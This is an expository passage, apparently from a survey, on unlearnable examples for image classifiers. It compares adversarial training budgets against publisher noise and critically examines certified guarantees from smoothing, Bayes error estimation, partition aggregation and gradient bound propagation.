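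If the publisher reverses the weak features instead, an adversarial budget equal to the publisher's is enough for robustness, provided $e_p$ is between $\eta/2$ and 1/2.

The table gives accuracies calculated from the model with $\eta=0.01$, $e_p=0.02$, $d=30{,}000$ and noise of standard deviation 1/3, when the publisher strengthens the features.

| Adversarial budget | Accuracy on clean data (%) | Accuracy under attacks of size $e_p$ (%) |
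|---|---|---|
| $e_p$ | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| $e_p+0.5\eta$ | 100.0 | 11.6 |
| $e_p+0.9\eta$ | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| $e_p+\eta$ | 99.9 | 99.8 |

Tao and colleagues call the budget $e_p+\eta$ necessary. It is necessary in the sense that any smaller budget leaves some weight on the weak features, but a slightly smaller budget still restores nearly all of the robustness. Clean accuracy is practically perfect throughout, so a trainer who cares only about ordinary images has no reason to use a budget above $e_p$.

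The same contrast appears on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues used what they call hypocritical noise, error-minimising noise from a slightly robust source model. They trained this model adversarially for ten epochs with a budget of 2/255, then perturbed each image with 100 PGD steps to lower the model's loss on it. The table shows results for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

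| Training data | Adversarial budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 8/255 | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Error-minimising | 8/255 | 83.67 | 47.25 |
| RobustEM | 8/255 | 85.63 | 33.09 |
| Hypocritical | 8/255 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Hypocritical | 14/255 | 80.00 | 48.63 |

At equal budgets, hypocritical noise raises clean accuracy by about six points and lowers accuracy under attack by more than eleven. RobustEM has a similar effect, although Fu and colleagues designed it to reduce clean accuracy. RobustEM noise took about 22.5 hours to generate on the same task, while an improved version of the hypocritical noise took 36 minutes and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack slightly more.

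Tao and colleagues also tested whether the network trained on hypocritical data relied on weak features, as their model predicts. They gave each image a random new label and added small adversarial noise that made the network predict that label. A second network, trained only on these relabelled images, can do well on clean test images only if the noise contains features that are useful for ordinary classification. Its accuracy on clean test images was 56.77% when the noise came from the network trained on hypocritical data, compared with 27.46% when it came from one trained on clean data.

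A budget of 14/255 restores the lost robustness and is within the theoretical limit of 16/255. Of two other forms of adversarial training, TRADES did best at 12/255 and MART at 14/255. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend that trainers who need robustness use about 1.5 to 1.75 times the publisher's budget. The larger budget lowers clean accuracy by eight points on the hypocritical data, and finding the right value takes several full runs of adversarial training.

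## Guarantees on how much a model can learn from protected data

The budget theorems describe the data the trainer learns from, but not how accurate the trained model will be. Other researchers have tried to bound the accuracy, and they call their results "certified" or "provable" in several senses. A publisher wants an upper limit on accuracy, so that no trainer can do well with the images, while a trainer wants a lower limit, so that no noise within a given budget can do much harm.

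### An upper limit around a reference model

*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives publishers an upper limit on how much a model can learn from their altered images. The limit covers only models whose weights are scattered around those of a reference model, which the publisher trains on the altered images. A limit covering every model that any form of training could produce from the images can't be computed, and it would reveal little about them because some forms of training ignore the images.

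Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights of the reference model. The publisher makes many noisy copies of the model by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, then measures each copy's accuracy on clean test images. Let $h_q(\theta)$ be the $q$-quantile of accuracy among noisy copies of $\theta$. For $q=0.9$, this is the lowest accuracy such that at least nine in ten copies score at or below it. Researchers had earlier applied this method, called smoothing, to a network's inputs to certify resistance to adversarial noise.

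The limit also allows the centre of the population to move. For any shift $v$ of Euclidean length at most $\eta$,

$$h_q(\hat\theta+v)\;\le\;h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta),\qquad \bar q=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The right-hand side of the inequality is the certified $(q,\eta)$-learnability of the dataset. The proof uses the fact that moving a Gaussian by $\eta$ changes the probability of any set of weights by a limited amount. If a share $\bar q$ of the copies score below some level before the move, at least a share $q$ still do afterwards.

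The publisher computes the limit as follows:

1. Train the reference model on the altered images, with random noise on its weights during training so that it learns to tolerate such noise.
2. Draw 1,000 noisy copies and measure their accuracy on clean test images.
3. Sort the results, find the accuracy at position $\bar q$, and move up the list far enough to allow for sampling error with 99% confidence.

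With $q=0.9$, $\sigma=0.8$ and $\eta=1$, $\bar q$ is 0.994, so the limit is practically the highest accuracy among the 1,000 copies. That many copies can't certify a radius beyond about $1.3\sigma$, and a million would only extend it to about $3.2\sigma$.

Wang, Xue and colleagues also designed noise to lower the limit. Their provably unlearnable examples (PUEs) carry class-wise error-minimising noise that the publisher optimises over many random changes to the source model's weights. The table gives the certified limits in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with $q=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.8$.

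| CIFAR-10 with | $\eta=0.1$ | $\eta=0.5$ | $\eta=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 10.65 | 11.52 | 13.43 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 11.56 | 12.48 | 14.33 |
| One-pixel | 10.65 | 11.55 | 13.65 |

On CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the limits for PUEs are between 1% and 2%, where guessing would give 1%.

### Does the limit cover a real trainer?

These limits are far below what trainers have achieved. The highest limit in the table for class-wise error-minimising noise is 14.33%, but Cai and colleagues used strong compression to train a ResNet-18 to 81.93%. Both figures can be true because the limit applies only to weights drawn at random from the population around the reference model, and holds with probability 0.9. The limit's value to a publisher depends on whether a trainer's network behaves like such a random draw.

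The guarantee doesn't cover a trainer who uses a DenseNet, because its weights don't correspond to those of a ResNet-18. To test whether it would cover another ResNet-18, Wang, Xue and colleagues trained ten of them on PUEs with different starting weights, batch orders and augmentations. The difference between two networks in a single weight had a standard deviation of 0.01. Over about 11 million weights, that gives a distance of about 33, while the certified radius is at most 1. They compared the ten networks with one another, not with the reference model. The small differences in individual weights may also mean only that all the weights are small, since two unrelated sets of small weights would be just as close.

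The researchers argue that the random noise makes the covered region much wider than its radius. At $\sigma=0.25$, most noisy copies have most of their weights within 0.5 of the reference model's, and a trained network could easily fall inside that range. But the guarantee applies to random draws, and up to a tenth of these may exceed the limit. A typical draw is about 830 away from the centre, and random changes of that size are very unlikely to produce a good classifier. A trainer finds good weights by searching, so the weights that work well could all be among the exceptions.

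Fine-tuning experiments suggest that a network trained on altered images has weights close to ones that classify clean images well. Wang, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had been trained in the ordinary way on altered CIFAR-10 images, using 20% of the clean training images and limiting how far the weights could move. Accuracy rose from 11.89% to 78.55% for error-minimising noise and from 11.62% to 72.37% for PUEs, and most of the gain came within a distance of 1 from the original weights. A trainer with that many clean images could do better by discarding the altered ones. Fu and colleagues reached 83.37% with mild adversarial training on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10.

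The reference model for PUEs was much harder to recover, going only from 10.68% to 12.98%. The researchers take this as evidence that the limit is tight. But they had trained this model to withstand random weight changes with a total length of hundreds, so a move of one or two could hardly affect it. Its resistance probably comes from that training rather than from the images, since an ordinary network trained on PUEs recovered well.

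With error-minimising noise and a reference model trained without weight noise, the published limit at $\eta=1$ was 9.02%. A model that calls every picture a cat would get 10%. Fine-tuning brought the same reference model close to 60% within a distance of 2. (The published limits include offsets to compensate for differences between reference models, which may explain a value below chance.)

In experiments, PUEs resist fine-tuning somewhat better than error-minimising noise, by about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100, but this advantage is not proven. Wang, Xue and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their limit and the best accuracy a trainer could reach, and hope to extend the certified region to weights produced by methods such as adversarial training.

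### Raising the Bayes error

A guarantee that held for every classifier would avoid the problem of which weights it covers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, look for one in the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given distribution of images and labels:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)\Big].$$

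If images that look exactly like $x$ are cats 80% of the time and dogs 20% of the time, the best possible classifier labels them "cat" and is wrong 20% of the time. More training data or a larger network can't reduce this error.

The publisher doesn't know these probabilities and estimates them from the labels of similar images:

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=c}s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)}.$$

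Here $s$ is a similarity score that falls with distance. For photographs, the researchers measure distance between the features that a ResNet-18 computes, while limiting the noise to 8/255 per pixel value. They use projected gradient steps to raise the estimated Bayes error, which moves images of different classes closer together in those features. Error-minimising noise instead makes the classes easier to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

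The theorem behind the title guarantees only that, if the steps are small enough, the estimated Bayes error of the altered images is at least as high as that of the originals. Leaving the images unchanged would also satisfy this, and a publisher could get the same guarantee from any method by discarding changes that lower the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images $n$ grows. But one term in their error bound is proportional to $1/(\sqrt n\,w^{m/2})$, where $w$ is the width of the similarity function and $m$ is the number of features. For a standard ResNet-18, which has 512 features, and $w=0.5$, the publisher would need about $10^{154}$ images to bring this fraction down to 1.

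The true Bayes error of the altered images is almost certainly far below 24.53%. The noise is hardly visible, so a person can sort the altered images about as well as the originals, and the Bayes error can't be higher than a person's error rate. The estimate probably rose because the classes now overlap in the features of one network.

### From altered images to clean ones

Even a real increase in the Bayes error would limit accuracy only on altered images, while the publisher wants the model to fail on clean ones. Suppose each image is a single pixel, with brightness spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.48 in one class and from 0.52 to 0.60 in the other. A threshold at 0.50 separates the classes, so the Bayes error is zero. If the publisher brightens the darker class by 0.05 and darkens the brighter one by 0.05, three quarters of each class overlaps with the other, and the Bayes error rises to 37.5%.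 But the midpoint between the altered classes is still 0.50, so a trainer who puts the threshold there classifies every clean image correctly.

A low Bayes error on the altered images doesn't guarantee high accuracy on clean ones either. Images with error-minimising noise have a Bayes error close to zero, yet a network trained on them may do no better than chance on clean images. Neither a high nor a low Bayes error therefore determines clean accuracy, and the evidence that this noise works comes from experiments.

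In those experiments, the noise works when every image carries it, though less well than several older types. Five networks trained on fully altered CIFAR-10 reached between 18.14% and 30.54% accuracy on clean test images. With half of the training images altered, accuracy was 69.68%, compared with 91.16% from training on the clean half alone. Adding images with error-minimising noise to the same clean half raised accuracy slightly, to 92.51%. Most unlearnable examples contribute little to a mixture, but the examples tested here lower accuracy, so a trainer would have a strong reason to find and discard them. The drop probably occurs because an image that resembles another class acts somewhat like an image with a wrong label.

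Adversarial training on the fully altered data reached 74.5% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 21.5% lower than training on the original images. That figure appears to be relative, since ordinary training reaches 95% on clean data, a difference of about 20.5 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from adversarial training itself, which reaches only about 85% on clean CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. If the researchers used that budget, the noise accounts for about ten points. They call the model "largely unusable", but adversarial training recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary training loses on the altered data.

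### Majority votes and why they don't help

The best-known certified defences for trainers divide the data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), the trainer splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. The trainer assigns each image to a part using a hash of that image alone, so altering one image can't move the others. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee holds because each image affects a bounded number of classifiers, so a bad image can change only a bounded number of votes.

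Suppose a trainer splits CIFAR-10's 50,000 images into 250 parts of about 200 and trains one classifier on each part. In the best case, all 250 classifiers agree on a test image, and the majority stays the same as long as fewer than 125 votes change. Altering an image may change its hash and move it to another part, which can change two votes. The result is therefore guaranteed for up to 62 altered images, or about 0.12% of the dataset. If the publisher alters all 50,000 images, all 250 votes could change, so the method gives no guarantee.

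Splitting the data into more parts wouldn't solve the problem. Even with one image per part, the majority vote would no longer be guaranteed once half of the votes could change, and each classifier would have only one image to learn from.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* certifies at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images in one setting, and against 20 in another. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method but still assumes a bounded number of insertions and deletions. Both defences allow each poisoned image to be anything, so their guarantees are no stronger when a publisher's noise is small.

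### Bounding every model the noise could produce

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, use the size of the noise directly. Their method follows ordinary training and keeps a lower and an upper bound for every weight:

1. Set both bounds to the weight's starting value.
2. For each batch, bound the gradient that could result from any weights within the current bounds and any allowed change to up to $n$ of the images.
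3. Update the lower bound with the largest possible gradient and the upper bound with the smallest, so that the range covers every possible outcome.
4. After training, check for each test image whether every set of weights within the bounds gives the right answer. The share of images that pass is the certified accuracy.

The researchers note that their framework covers unlearnable examples. A trainer who has only altered images can still use it, because the clean versions lie within the same budget. The final weight ranges therefore include the weights the same training run would have produced from clean data. If every set of weights within those ranges gives the same answer for a test image, the trainer's model must agree with the clean-data model on that image. The trainer can check this without a label.

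So far the method works only for small models, such as the 50-neuron network for household electricity use, or for small budgets. In an image experiment, Sosnin and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 neurons to sort retinal scans into normal and abnormal. They pretrained it without one type of abnormality, then added that type and fine-tuned only the dense part, in batches of 6,000 images. When the possible changes exceeded 0.02 on about 500 images per batch, the certified accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this limit is a change of about 5/255 to a twelfth of the images, while the standard unlearnable dataset has changes of 8/255 to all of them.

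The main problem is that the bounds are loose. They assume the worst case for every weight at once, which no single set of altered images could cause, and the excess grows with each update and each layer. The usual loss function for problems with more than two classes makes them looser still. Useful results therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than normal. Computing time is a smaller problem. The researchers say that computing the bounds typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, although their own timings show nearly ten times as long for the retinal scans. *Abstract Gradient Training* later brought poisoning, differential privacy and unlearning (removing the influence of particular training examples) into one framework.

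Tighter bounds alone would not give a useful certificate for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with noise of 8/255. Such noise can reduce a ResNet-18's accuracy to about 10%, and a valid lower bound on accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under the worst allowed noise. The trainer would first need a method that withstands the noise, such as adversarial training, and the certificate would have to cover that method's search for perturbations as well as its weight updates.
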